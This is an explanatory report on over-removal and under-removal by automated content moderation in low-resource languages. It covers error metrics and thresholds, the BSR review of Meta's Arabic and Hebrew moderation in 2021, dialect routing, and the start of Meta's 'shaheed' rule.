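# Over-Removal and Under-Removal by Automated Moderation in Low-Resource Languages

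## Two kinds of moderation error and how they are counted

Automated content moderation uses software to find and remove or restrict social media posts that break a platform's rules. The software makes two kinds of mistake. Over-enforcement means removing or penalising content that the rules allow, and under-enforcement means leaving up content that they forbid. Speakers of low-resource languages, for which little labelled digital text exists to train the software, can suffer from both at once. It is hard to establish how much of each they suffer, because wrong removals are far easier to count than missed violations.

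### The path of a post

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has published a description of each stage of its moderation system. A post enters the system when software flags it before anyone complains, which is called proactive detection, or when a user reports it. According to Meta's *How technology detects violations* (2023), proactive detection accounts for more than 90% of the content the company acts on for most types of violation.

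Automated moderation starts with a classifier, a program that scores how likely a post is to break a given rule. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a separate system that uses this prediction to delete the post, demote it (show it to fewer people) or send it to a human reviewer. The confidence threshold is the score above which the platform acts automatically. If a platform sets the threshold at 0.95, it immediately deletes a post that scores 0.97, while one that scores 0.80 may wait for a reviewer or stay up. Meta's software also acts on new posts that match, or nearly match, something already judged to break the rules. This works well against copied images, but if the first judgement was wrong, the error repeats on every copy.

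Reviewers cannot look at every post, so Meta prioritizes posts by how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break a rule (Meta, *How Meta prioritizes content for review*, 2024). If that likelihood comes from a classifier that handles a language badly, a dangerous post in that language may sit far down the queue or never enter it. Reporting the post does not guarantee that a person will read it, because Meta's software resolves reports automatically wherever it can analyse the post. Meta plans to hand enforcement to newer AI systems once they consistently beat its existing methods in tests, though users will still be able to report posts and appeal decisions (Meta, *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, 2026).

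A removal usually brings a strike, a penalty recorded against the account. Under the scale in Meta's *Restricting accounts*, last updated in 2024, the first strike on Facebook normally brings only a warning. A user with two to six strikes temporarily loses particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh strike blocks the user from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and later ones for thirty. Violations of stricter policies, such as the one on dangerous organisations, can bring extra restrictions from the first strike. Meta notifies the user, who can appeal. If the appeal succeeds, Meta restores the post and cancels the strike.

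### Errors against the platform's own rules

The consultancy BSR reviewed Meta's conduct during the May 2021 fighting in Israel and Palestine. Its 2022 report for the company uses the two terms in the sense given above. It counts both wrongful removals and wrongful account penalties as over-enforcement, and failure to penalise an offending account as under-enforcement.

Both kinds of error are measured against the platform's rules, which may themselves be at fault. Suppose a rule forbids all praise of a listed organisation, and the software removes a post praising a hospital which that organisation runs. The removal correctly enforces what may be a bad rule. A better classifier would still remove the post and would catch more like it. A bad rule and a classifier error look alike to the user, and both can be present together. For Arabic content, BSR pointed both to policies that build in legal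 obligations concerning designated terrorist organisations and to classifiers that may make more errors on Palestinian dialect.

An error rate also depends on who judges the posts. In *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) ran five openly available systems on test sentences in eleven languages. Native speakers checked the sentences when the tests were built. In French, they labelled as hateful 55% of the sentences that resemble hate speech but that the tests class as harmless. Where people disagree this much, the choice of judge can greatly change a published error rate.

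### Precision, recall and the false positive rate

Three ratios do most of the work in measuring moderation:

- Precision = correct removals ÷ all removals
- Recall = correct removals ÷ all rule-breaking posts
- False positive rate = wrong removals ÷ all permitted posts

Suppose the prevalence of rule-breaking posts, meaning their share of all posts, is 0.3%. (Meta estimates prevalence from views, and in the second quarter of 2026 it put violent and graphic content on Facebook at about 0.2%.) A million posts then include 3,000 that break a rule and 997,000 that are permitted. A classifier with a recall of 60% removes 1,800 of the 3,000 and misses 1,200. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also removes 9,970 permitted posts. Only 1,800 of the 11,770 removed posts broke a rule, so precision is about 15%.

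A false positive rate of 1% can produce many wrong removals because it applies to a very large number of permitted posts. With prevalence *p*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the share of all posts that the software flags is *rp* + *f*(1 − *p*), and precision is *rp* divided by that share. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) uses the same identity at Pinterest to work out how labelling mistakes distort its estimates. It notes that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes roughly half of all detections false. In the example above, reaching 90% precision at the same recall would mean cutting wrong removals from 9,970 to 200, or about one permitted post in 5,000.

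Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, hides the problem. The classifier in the example is 98.9% accurate, but a system that removed nothing would score 99.7%. Wei, Zufall and Jia (2024), in *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, show the same thing with real data. (The Digital Services Act, or DSA, is the European Union law that requires platforms to report on their moderation, including the accuracy of automated tools.) They built a filter from ten keywords and ran it on 1.7 million comments from news sites, of which 5.9% were toxic. Its accuracy was nearly 95%, even though it caught only a third of the toxic comments and its precision was 58%.

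Platforms can also choose between denominators. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) gives wrongful removals as less than 0.1% of everything posted on Facebook and Instagram, and the same errors as about one in ten removals. The more recent figures in Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) are similar, with precision (the share of removals that were correct) of around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

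These global averages reveal little about any one language. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), people relabel a sample of the content the company has acted on, in several languages. Spam alone accounts for hundreds of millions of actions on Facebook each quarter, against fewer than ten million for violence and incitement, so an overall figure mostly reflects how well Meta recognises spam. To count wrong removals, the company therefore measures precision separately for narrower groups of content. Where a group has too few samples, Meta uses the precision of the next broader group, according to its *False Positive Volume* (2025). Meta does not say whether it divides the groups by language. If it does, a small language's error rate could be measured largely on content in bigger languages. Averages over time can also mislead. A bug briefly more than doubled the number of false positives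 in late 2025, according to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026).

### Moving the threshold

A platform can reduce either error by moving the threshold, but this increases the other. A simple model shows the size of the trade-off. Suppose the scores of permitted posts and rule-breaking posts form overlapping bell curves of the same width. The worked example then corresponds to centres about 2.6 standard deviations apart. A weaker classifier, used here for comparison, has centres 1.5 standard deviations apart. The results for the million posts are as follows.

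| Classifier and threshold | False positive rate | Recall | Wrong removals | Misses | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger, low threshold | 5% | 82.5% | 49,850 | 525 | 5% |
| Stronger, middle threshold | 1% | 60% | 9,970 | 1,200 | 15% |
| Stronger, high threshold | 0.1% | 30.5% | 997 | 2,085 | 48% |
| Weaker, low threshold | 6.7% | 50% | about 66,600 | 1,500 | 2% |
| Weaker, high threshold | 1% | 20.4% | 9,970 | 2,387 | 6% |

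With the stronger classifier, moving from the middle threshold to the high one wrongly removes almost 9,000 fewer permitted posts but misses 885 more violations. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed post can do, which has to be judged and can't be calculated. The weaker classifier has worse trade-offs at every threshold. At its low threshold, it makes more of both errors than the stronger one does at the middle threshold. To limit wrong removals to 9,970, it has to miss nearly twice as many violations.

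In *Hate Speech Prevalence Has Dropped by Almost 50% on Facebook*, Rosen (2021) wrote as Meta's vice-president of integrity that the company kept a high threshold for automatically removing hate speech. A lower one would also remove posts that only resemble hate speech, including those by people describing or condemning abuse they had received. Posts that condemn abuse are called counterspeech, and they often quote the words they condemn. This concern is supported by tests on real tweets in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), where lowering the threshold to catch more hate speech filled the output with false positives.

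A single threshold can also produce different errors in different languages. One system that Sabadin and colleagues tested, a toxicity classifier, typically gave harmless sentences a score of 0.03 in French and 0.83 in Portuguese. With the threshold at 0.5 in both, it flagged 42% of the harmless look-alikes in French and 58% in Portuguese. It missed 54% of the implicit hate (hateful statements without slurs or profanity) in French and 25% in Portuguese. The classifier could barely tell the two kinds of sentence apart in either language, so which error was more common depended on where its scores fell relative to the threshold.

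The obvious remedy is a separate threshold for each language. Vangala and Navya (2026) tested this in *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages*, using a lightweight model trained to sort news articles in 16 African languages by topic. The model was meant to mislabel at most 10% of articles automatically and pass uncertain ones to a person. A shared threshold met that target on average, but in Somali only 79.5% of the automatic labels were correct. A threshold set on Somali data alone raised that to 94.4%, but it also raised the share of Somali articles that needed a human reader from 9.5% to 42.9%. These figures do not carry over to moderation, because sorting news is easier to define than judging hate speech. The same trade-off should still apply, and a platform with few Somali-speaking reviewers would struggle to handle the extra work.

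### Low-resource languages, and the awkward case of Arabic

A language is low-resource when little usable text exists in it. Nicholas and Bhatia's *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages* (2023) puts Bengali, Vietnamese and Farsi among the lower-resource languages, although each has tens or hundreds of millions of speakers. Tigrinya and Uyghur are worse off. What little text they have on the web may be only some encyclopedia articles and parliamentary records, or bad machine translations full of words that no native speaker uses. A moderation classifier needs posts that someone who knows the language has labelled as breaking or not breaking a rule, and these are even scarcer.

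Arabic doesn't fit the definition of a low-resource language well. It has hundreds of millions of speakers and a large written literature, and Sabadin and colleagues state that none of their eleven languages, including Arabic, is low-resource. Nicholas and Bhatia call it low-resource because of its dialects. People post in Moroccan, Palestinian or Iraqi Arabic, which differ from one another and from the formal written language, and a word's meaning can change from one region to the next. A model that has learned the dialect with the most text may apply that dialect's meaning to all the others. It makes more sense to judge each dialect separately, since formal Arabic has plenty of text but many spoken varieties don't.

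Current systems struggle even with the version of Arabic used in standard tests. PolyGuard, a moderation model released in 2025 with Arabic among its seventeen training languages, flagged 69% of the harmless Arabic sentences that resembled hate speech in tests by Sabadin and colleagues, and missed 16% of the implicit hate. In nine of the other languages it flagged 59% to 65% and missed under 6%. Arabic had the highest rate of false flags and the second-highest rate of misses, after Hindi in Latin script. This evidence is limited because the sentences came from templates, PolyGuard's makers built it to judge requests to chatbots, and the study's three authors all have ties to a company that develops moderation software. Still, native speakers told the hateful Arabic sentences from the harmless ones fairly well, so the test itself is unlikely to explain the errors.

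### Three ways to build a classifier

The most direct way is to collect posts in the language, have native speakers label them, and train a classifier on the result. Nicholas and Bhatia recount that platforms used to do this separately for each language and type of harm. The classifier learns from real local usage, but the process is slow and expensive, and if the sample leaves out a dialect, the classifier fails on that dialect. They cite an Arabic classifier trained on only a few examples of one dialect. It misread words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and large-scale takedowns of posts by and for LGBTQ+ people followed.

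Transfer from a multilingual model needs far fewer labels. Developers start with a language model trained on text in many languages, mostly English, and train it further on labelled examples of rule-breaking, which may also be mostly English. The model has linked words across languages, so some of what it learns in one carries over to others, though local meanings carry over least. Nicholas and Bhatia give the example of *uso*, the Basque word for dove, which people also use as a homophobic insult. A model that associates doves with peace could easily miss the insult.

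The third way is to translate the post into English and run an English classifier on the translation, so the developer doesn't have to train a classifier in the original language. The results then depend on the translation system, which also has little training data in these languages. If it translates a slur as a neutral word, the classifier can't detect the slur. The classifier may also flag a harmless idiom as a threat if the idiom is translated literally.

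In practice developers mix these methods. Recent multilingual moderation models, including PolyGuard, relied heavily on machine-translated English examples, which introduces translation errors earlier, during training. *LionGuard 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) describes a small classifier for Singapore, trained on local data using a multilingual model's numerical representations of text. It covers English, Chinese, Malay and, in part, Tamil, and it beat several commercial and open systems across 17 benchmarks. This suggests that local labels matter more than model size, at least in a rich city-state whose government could pay for them.

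Setting a threshold takes much less data than training. Vangala and Navya found that 100 to 200 labelled examples per language were enough, provided they resembled the posts the system would process. When they set thresholds on one official split of a tweet dataset and tested on another, the method fell well short of its 90% target in Moroccan and Algerian Arabic.

### Why one error is easier to see

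When a platform wrongly removes a post, the user usually gets a notice and can appeal. A successful appeal leaves a record of the error, but these records are incomplete. BSR found that false strikes stayed in place for users who never appealed, and that Meta did not tell people when it reduced the visibility of their posts.

When moderation misses a violating post, nobody gets a notice. The error becomes known only if a reader recognises the violation and reports it. Dobi and colleagues list reasons this often does not happen: people under-report many harms, some users do not report content they sought out, and rare violations yield too few reports to track a trend. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violations correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

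The proactive detection rate, which platforms have often advertised, does not measure under-removal because it covers only content that was removed. Rosen reported in 2021 that Facebook's software had found over 97% of the hate speech the company removed, up from 23.6% when it began publishing the figure, and he conceded that the rate does not show what the company misses. If a system finds and removes 10 of 1,000 violations in a language whose speakers report nothing, its proactive rate is 100% and its recall is 1%.

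Counting only wrong removals can make a failing system look accurate. One system tested by Sabadin and colleagues was a plain list of offensive words. It flagged none of the harmless sentences in Hindi, the best result for any language. But its Hindi words were in Devanagari script and the test sentences were in Latin letters, so it also missed every hateful one.

Users also complain about posts that platforms fail to remove, sometimes in large numbers. Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body certified under the DSA to settle disputes between users and platforms, received about 12,400 eligible disputes between April 2025 and March 2026. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), users wanted an account restored in 44% of these disputes and a removed post restored in 16%, while 39% concerned content that a platform had left up. Among the cases in which it could examine the content,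 it disagreed with the platform on 52% of removals and 63% of the posts left up. These figures do not give the rate of either error, because they cover only decisions that somebody contested. Organised user groups helped make March 2026 the busiest month. The complaint forms are available in seven European languages, but not in Arabic or Somali.

Finding out which error is larger requires sampling posts whether or not anyone has complained about them. Precision can be estimated from a sample of removed posts, but recall also requires a sample of posts still online, which takes far more labelling because violations there are rare. Wei and colleagues aimed to estimate such a share to within 20% of its true value, with 95% confidence. In the worked example, that standard requires about 530 labelled posts to estimate precision and about 79,000 to estimate the share of violations still online.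 They found that sorting posts by classifier score before sampling could cut the labelling by up to half, but people who can read the language would still have to label some 40,000 posts, and the reduction is smaller when the classifier is weak.

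## Arabic and Hebrew on Facebook and Instagram in May 2021

In the spring of 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families from Sheikh Jarrah, a neighbourhood of East Jerusalem, grew into eleven days of war between Israel and Hamas, the armed movement that governed Gaza. Palestinian users complained that Facebook and Instagram were deleting their posts about these events, while other groups complained that antisemitic posts and calls to violence stayed up. That September the Oversight Board, which is funded by Meta but reviews its moderation decisions independently, called for an outside review of whether the company moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned the review from BSR, whose September 2022 report is unusual in looking for both over-removal and under-removal in both languages.

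### What BSR could measure

BSR worked on the review from September 2021 to April 2022. It interviewed Meta staff and also users and organisations in Israel, Palestine and elsewhere. Meta gave BSR internal data, including Arabic and Hebrew moderation cases from Israel or Palestine, and BSR also examined individual removals and account restrictions. Meta (2022) described the work as "rapid human rights due diligence", which is less than a full impact assessment, and BSR warned readers not to treat it as an audit.

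The published report contains no error rates. BSR used the internal data to check what people had told it in interviews, but judged the data not good enough to disclose. When BSR writes that over-enforcement was "greater" in one language than the other, a reader can't tell whether the difference was 10% or tenfold.

BSR also had no reliable count of how many posts in each language broke the rules. Meta had prevalence figures for whole markets, such as the Arabic-speaking one, but not for single countries, so BSR could not work out how many posts Meta should have removed in Israel and Palestine. Meta had no specific metric for under-enforcement.

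### Both errors in both languages

BSR found wrong removals and missed violations in Arabic and in Hebrew, but not in the same proportions.

| Language | Over-enforcement | Under-enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Greater per user than in Hebrew, according to Meta's internal data | Individual cases, including incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas |
| Hebrew | Individual cases of wrongly removed posts and wrongly restricted Israeli accounts | Greater than in Arabic, according to internal documents and interviews |

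BSR's evidence on wrong removals in Arabic was stronger than its evidence on misses in Hebrew. For the wrong removals, it had figures from Meta, though it could not publish them. For the misses, it relied on internal documents and on what Meta's staff told it. The staff had good reason to expect misses, because Meta had no Hebrew classifier for hostile speech and had lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contractors in the weeks before the fighting.

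BSR compared over-enforcement per user, to allow for the different numbers of Arabic and Hebrew speakers in Israel and Palestine. This measures how much each group's users were affected by errors, but it is not a false positive rate, which is the share of permitted posts wrongly removed. Software that wrongly removes 1% of permitted posts would remove 200 from a group of 1,000 users who write 20 permitted posts each, but 100 from a group of the same size who write 10 each. People living through a war may post more than usual, and more of their posts will mention weapons, deaths and armed groups. BSR acknowledged that it had no data on whether Arabic and Hebrew posts broke the rules at different rates, so it could not adjust for that either.

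Proactive detection rates were also significantly higher in Arabic than in Hebrew. This fits both parts of the finding, because software that scans one language more closely will catch more violations in that language and also make more mistakes.

BSR could say even less about the scale of antisemitic posts. Organisations that track antisemitism had documented clear violations that Meta left up, though BSR could not verify their data. Meta recorded the severity of hate speech but not its target, so Meta could not tell whether antisemitic posts had become more common in May 2021. Some of these posts were in small European languages, which BSR thought Meta's staff did not know well enough.

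*Who Should Set the Standards?* (Magdy, Mubarak and Salminen, 2025) provides a partial check on the Arabic finding from outside the company. Its sample is 448 Arabic posts that Facebook had deleted and for which users had supplied enough detail through a form published on 23 May 2021, two days after the fighting largely ended. Ten Arab annotators judged each post against a translated summary of Facebook's rules, without knowing that the posts came from Facebook or had been removed. They found no violation in 59.4% of their 4,480 judgments. For 53% of the posts, at least seven of the ten annotators saw no violation, and for 33%, at least seven saw one.

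These figures do not measure Facebook's error rate in Arabic. The users volunteered after one of the researchers advertised the form to some 10,000 followers, and 93% of responses called Facebook "highly biased". Only 4% came from Palestine, against 44% from Egypt. The annotators also worked from one-sentence versions of the rules, with no list of banned organisations. They readily found violations in posts that insulted Jews, Indians or atheists. Their disagreements with Facebook were mostly over support for Palestinians and for Palestinian armed groups, and posts about those groups and their leaders made up 41% of the sample. One post asked God to have mercy on Ahmed Yassin, the founder of Hamas, and none of the ten annotators wanted it removed. Facebook banned praise of Hamas, so it may have applied its own rule correctly. The study shows a wide gap between how Arab readers understood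 the rules and how Facebook enforced them, but it can't show how much of that gap came from faulty software and how much from an unpopular policy.

### Why the errors differed

The simplest cause BSR named is that Meta had a hostile speech classifier for Arabic but not for Hebrew. For Hebrew, Meta relied more on user reports and human reviewers, so its software wrongly removed fewer posts, but Meta missed more Hebrew posts that broke its rules.

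BSR suggested that the Arabic classifiers might do worse on Palestinian Arabic because the dialect is less common, which left fewer examples to learn from, and because those examples were labelled by human reviewers who did not always know the dialect. If a reviewer from another region mistakes a Palestinian expression for a threat, that mistake becomes a training label, and the classifier repeats it on similar posts. Hebrew reviewers rarely face this problem, because Hebrew is more standardised and most of its speakers live in Israel. BSR did not test this explanation, but it listed dialect errors in the software and in the assignment of reviewers as possible causes for Meta to investigate.

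Meta also removed some posts because of terrorist lists, and these removals were not necessarily errors. Its policy on dangerous organisations draws on its obligations under US law, which forbids "material support" for groups that the State Department designates as foreign terrorist organisations. BSR noted that governments' terrorist lists focus disproportionately on people and groups that identify as Muslim. Hamas, a listed organisation, also governed Gaza, and Meta made no exception for praising what it did as a government. A Palestinian could therefore break the rule by commenting on local politics in a way that an Israeli could not. Breaches of this policy also brought heavier penalties, so a wrong decision harmed the user more.

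Critics questioned which groups Meta listed as well as the law behind the list. Civil society groups told BSR that the list omitted some violent Israeli extremist groups. The Century Foundation, a US think tank, objected that Meta placed most far-right entities in a lower tier, where users were free to praise them. BSR warned that leaving out known Israeli groups could amount to discrimination, though it did not think the list should contain equal numbers of Palestinian and Israeli groups.

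Meta also tightened some rules for the crisis. It declared Jerusalem a "temporary high-risk location" on 23 April and extended this to all of Israel, the West Bank and Gaza on 13 May. In such places it restricts calls to bring weapons and enforces its rule on veiled threats more rigorously. Veiled threats are hard to recognise without knowing the local context, so stricter enforcement required more from reviewers just as Meta was running short of them.

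On peak days the number of cases rose as much as tenfold, and Meta had too few reviewers in either language. A team that can just keep up on an ordinary day can review only one case in ten when cases rise tenfold. The rest wait, or software decides them. Meta had software to act on hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew, so the shortage of reviewers probably led to over-removal in Arabic and under-removal in Hebrew.

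Wrong removals also left false strikes on users' accounts, which reduced the visibility of their later posts and stayed on record unless they appealed. BSR considered this especially serious for journalists and activists, who needed an audience then. Users also lost reach for reasons other than penalties. On 5 and 6 May, a worldwide technical fault affected Instagram stories that re-shared posts. Meta also deliberately reduced the reach of all repeatedly reshared content in Israel and Palestine, regardless of its message, to lower the risk of violence.

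BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, meaning policies and practices that looked neutral but affected Palestinian and Arabic-speaking users differently. It found no evidence that Meta or its employees meant to favour either side.

### How #AlAqsa disappeared from search

On 7 May, Israeli police entered the Al-Aqsa Mosque in Jerusalem, one of the holiest sites in Islam, during prayers. Users posted about it under the hashtag #AlAqsa, and on 11 May Meta received reports that the hashtag no longer worked on Instagram. This was the best-known error of that month, and it did not involve a classifier's judgement.

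According to BSR, an outsourced Meta worker had been copying names from an updated US Treasury list into a list of blocked hashtags. The Treasury list included the Al-Aqsa Brigade, an armed group named after the mosque. The worker added #AlAqsa, and Instagram hid the hashtag from search results. Meta published an explanation on 12 May.

An early Associated Press (AP) story, printed in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *Facebook’s language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021), reported that the company blamed its algorithms for mistaking the mosque for the armed group. BSR's account is more specific and points to a different remedy. Meta had no second person checking new blocklist entries, and a better Arabic classifier would have changed nothing because the software applied the blocklist as written.

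Meta has since added that check by having contractors propose keywords to internal expert teams, which decide whether to block them. Miranda Sissons, Meta's director of human rights, conceded that the error "never should have happened in the first place" (Sissons, in *An Independent Due Diligence Exercise into Meta’s Human Rights Impact*). A year later, Meta (2023) reported that it knew of no comparable mistake under the new process.

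### What the 77% figure measures

The AP story also draws on internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed to US regulators and Congress. The documents predate the fighting of May 2021. According to one of them, outsourced reviewers who struggled with the many dialects of Arabic were "flagging inoffensive Arabic posts as terrorist content 77% of the time". A shorter version of the story, MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism*, also attributes the figure to moderators, while other outlets have attributed it to algorithms. Meta has disputed the figure, although its statements in the AP story do not address it.

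Read literally, the phrase means that 77 of every 100 harmless posts received a terrorism flag, which is a false positive rate of 77%. That rate cannot apply to all Arabic posts, because Facebook would then have treated three-quarters of ordinary conversation in its third-most common language as terrorism. It is conceivable only for a selected set of posts, such as a queue that software or users had already marked as suspicious. If such a queue held 1,000 posts, half of which broke the rule, and reviewers flagged all 500 violations and 77% of the harmless posts, they would produce 885 flags, of which 385, or 44%, would be wrong.

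The phrase could also loosely mean that 77% of the terrorism flags were wrong, a precision of 23%. Reviewers working through the half-and-half queue would then have done better by flagging posts at random, since half of those flags would be right. The figure is more plausible if nearly all the posts in the queue were harmless.

A precision of 23% would be much less surprising for software that scans every post. In the worked example with a prevalence of 0.3% and a recall of 60%, a classifier has that precision if it wrongly flags only about 0.6% of permitted posts. The same 77% could therefore come from reviewers who misjudged most of the harmless posts they read, or from software that was right about more than 99% of harmless posts.

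| Who flagged the posts | 77% of harmless posts were flagged | 77% of flags were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers working through a queue | Possible; they misjudged most harmless posts they read | Possible if most posts in the queue were harmless |
| Software scanning all Arabic posts | Not credible | Possible with a false positive rate of about 0.6% |

The news stories do not show which reading is right. They do not report the sample size, which dialects were included, who judged the posts inoffensive, or whether Facebook removed them. The 77% figure therefore cannot be treated as a general error rate for Arabic moderation.

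Other details in the leaked documents are easier to interpret and support BSR's suspicion about dialects. Most of the reviewers were Moroccan. Their office in Casablanca had claimed in a survey that it could handle "every dialect", which another document called false. On one set of posts in Egyptian Arabic, reviewers flagged content incorrectly 90% of the time. Iraq had the highest reported volume of hate speech in the region, yet reviewers' knowledge of Iraqi Arabic was "close to non-existent".

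According to the documents, nearly half of the Arabic removals that users appealed were mistakes. In Magdy and colleagues' sample, about 300 users had appealed and only 16 got the restriction lifted. These results need not conflict, because people tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, which raises the error rate among appeals, and users who had already won their posts back had less reason to answer a survey about deleted posts.

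### A Hebrew classifier without enough Hebrew

By the time BSR's report came out, Meta had launched a Hebrew classifier for hostile speech. In its 2022 reply to BSR, Meta warned that accurate classifiers are harder to maintain in less widely spoken languages. By that measure, Hebrew was at a disadvantage because it has far fewer speakers than Arabic. In September 2023, Meta listed BSR's recommendation to develop functioning Hebrew classifiers as complete.

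Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, and the war in Gaza followed. Later that month, The Wall Street Journal reported that Meta had admitted internally that it had not been using the Hebrew classifier on Instagram comments because it lacked enough data for the system to work adequately. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* quotes the report. Meta lowered its threshold for hiding comments in the Palestinian territories during the same weeks.

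The Middle East Institute, a think tank in Washington, contrasted the admission with Meta's earlier claim of success. Both statements can technically be true, because Meta counted a recommendation as "complete" when it had fully or partly carried out what it had promised, and it had launched a classifier. But comments are a large part of what people write on Instagram, and without the classifier Meta had to rely on other tools and user reports to find hostile ones in Hebrew. By keeping the poorly trained classifier switched off, Meta avoided the wrong removals it would have made but missed more hostile comments.

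Nadim Nashif, who directs the Palestinian digital rights group 7amleh, told The Intercept that the classifier seemed "very ineffective". 7amleh had received hundreds of reports of incitement in Hebrew that was still online. Reporters at The Intercept searched Instagram for a Hebrew hashtag meaning roughly "erase Gaza" and found dozens of results. This is good evidence that Meta was missing violations in Hebrew, but not of what share it missed, since nobody knows how many similar posts it had removed.

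Meta may not have known how accurate its moderation of Hebrew hate speech was. In August 2024 The Guardian published a former employee's account, supported by internal documents, of how the company checked its moderation decisions. According to The New Arab's *Documents reveal Meta’s bias in moderating Arabic content over Hebrew* (2024) and L'Orient Today, the employee said that Meta did not evaluate the accuracy of its decisions on Hebrew hate speech in the way it did for Arabic.

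The employee's account seems inconsistent with what Meta told BSR in 2023. BSR had asked for a review of accuracy in Arabic terrorism enforcement, and Meta replied that it already had a "robust accuracy program" covering all markets and policy areas. The employee was anonymous, and Meta may have checked Hebrew decisions in some other way. But if the account is right, Meta had no comparable score to test whether the gap BSR found in 2021 had closed.

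### Matching posts to reviewers who know the dialect

At the time of the Haugen leak, Facebook had no system for sending an Arabic post to someone who understood its dialect, as the journalist Jeff Horwitz explained in an interview that KQED reported. BSR recommended that Meta build one and, separately, consider a classifier designed for particular dialects.

Meta took up the two ideas together. In 2022 its engineers began experimenting with software to identify a post's dialect. They then reviewed two years of data and concluded that sending posts to suitable reviewers would make decisions on the most serious content more precise. The 2023 update lists the recommendation on a dialect-specific classifier as complete, on the grounds that Meta would add dialect identification to its systems. But identifying a dialect is a different task from judging whether a post in that dialect breaks a rule.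 A system that recognises Palestinian Arabic can send a post to a more suitable reviewer, but the classifier that flagged the post may be as inaccurate as before.

Dialect routing took longer. Meta (2024) reported that during the war in Gaza it had been able to send Arabic posts to reviewers "more appropriately", and that it had added moderation staff for Hebrew, but it still listed dialect routing as unfinished. The full system started in November 2024, three and a half years after the fighting that BSR examined. It detects a post's dialect and sends the post to the moderators most likely to understand it. Meta designed the system to adjust when demand shifts.

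Meta (2025) wrote that it expected the system to reduce errors, but it gave no figures from before or after the launch, so outsiders can't check whether errors fell. Routing helps only with posts that reach a human reviewer, and only if Meta employs enough people who know the dialect. If there are too few Palestinian or Iraqi reviewers during a surge, a correctly identified post must either wait or go to someone less suitable. Better human decisions could eventually improve the classifiers too, if Meta uses them as new training labels.

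### What Meta finished and what it dropped

Some of Meta's other changes reduced the harm of wrong removals without making the software more accurate. Since February 2023, Facebook users have generally lost the ability to post only at the seventh strike, whereas before they could lose it at the second. In January 2024 Meta replaced its broad ban on praising dangerous organisations with a narrower one on "glorification", and it later loosened the ban on the word "shaheed" ("martyr"). It also allowed more political discussion of listed groups, for example in relation to elections and peace agreements. Meta still removes unclear references to the most serious listed events and ideologies, but no longer issues a strike for them. These changes address part of BSR's criticism of the rules, but the classifiers now have to distinguish glorification from discussion.

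On 30 October 2024, in a letter published as ARTICLE 19's *Israel and Palestine* (2024), a coalition of civil society groups told Meta that it had done too little about the problems BSR had described, above all the "disproportionate over-moderation of Palestine-related content". The groups called Meta's response to some of the key recommendations "lackluster". They wrote shortly before the dialect system started, so their criticism does not cover it.

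In its final update, in December 2025, Meta stated that it had fully implemented 16 of BSR's 21 recommendations, up from 10 a year earlier. Meta had completed two of the additional six during that year, dialect routing and faster handling of warnings from partner organisations. The other four were measures that it had already taken by September 2022 and had previously counted in a different category. "Fully implemented" is also generous, because for several of the 16 Meta had only ever promised to do part of what BSR asked.

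Meta was still working on one recommendation from BSR, which was to publish how many requests it receives from governments to remove posts that are legal but may break its rules, including requests from Israel's State Attorney's Office. Such requests may contribute to over-enforcement by directing reviewers' attention to one side's posts. Ashraf Zeitoon, who was Facebook's head of policy for the Middle East and North Africa until 2017, told the AP that Israeli agencies "flood our system" with requests and cause mistakes in Israel's favour. Facebook called it "completely inaccurate" to suggest that it removes posts solely under pressure from the Israeli government. The number of requests would help readers judge between these accounts, but Meta has cited the difficulty of collecting the figures from its internal systems.

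Meta dropped the remaining four recommendations. It had refused from the start to fund public research on how counterterrorism law should apply to social media, and in 2023 it decided not to publish the internal guidance its moderators use. In the final update, it also stopped working on more detailed explanations for strikes, citing higher priorities. Without such an explanation, a user who receives a false strike has less information for deciding whether and how to appeal.

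The fourth was a way to track how common hate speech is against particular groups, such as Jews, Muslims or Arabs. BSR found in 2022 that Meta had no such measure, and Meta still has none, citing limited resources and wider changes to its policies. The measure would show whether attacks on Jews or Palestinians increase during a war and how many of them Meta's moderation fails to remove.

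## The ban on "shaheed" and the lowered removal thresholds of October 2023

Some wrong removals follow from a company's own decisions, and better classifiers and better-matched reviewers cannot prevent them. Two such decisions by Meta heavily affected Arabic speakers. For years the company removed any post that called someone on its list of dangerous individuals "shaheed", an Arabic word usually translated as "martyr". After the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, it also lowered several confidence thresholds, so its software acted on posts and comments it would previously have left alone.

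### What the word means and what Meta banned

"Shaheed" comes from an Arabic root meaning to see or witness. Arabic speakers use it for people who die in wars, accidents or natural disasters, and for victims of terrorist attacks. It is also a first name and a surname. Many languages have borrowed it. The New Zealand government used its plural, *shuhada*, for the people killed in the Christchurch mosque shootings. Extremists also use it to glorify people who died while committing attacks.

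When Meta (2023) asked the Oversight Board for advice on the rule, it explained that it presumed "shaheed" meant "martyr", so it treated calling a listed person "shaheed" as praise, which it banned. Users could normally report on, condemn or neutrally discuss listed people, but those exceptions did not cover this word. A news outlet could quote someone else using it but could not use it in its own voice. Reporters in Pakistan, who use the term for listed people without sharing their ideology, therefore broke the rule. Each violation brought a severe strike, which leads to suspension faster than an ordinary one. Meta allowed the word for anyone not on the list.

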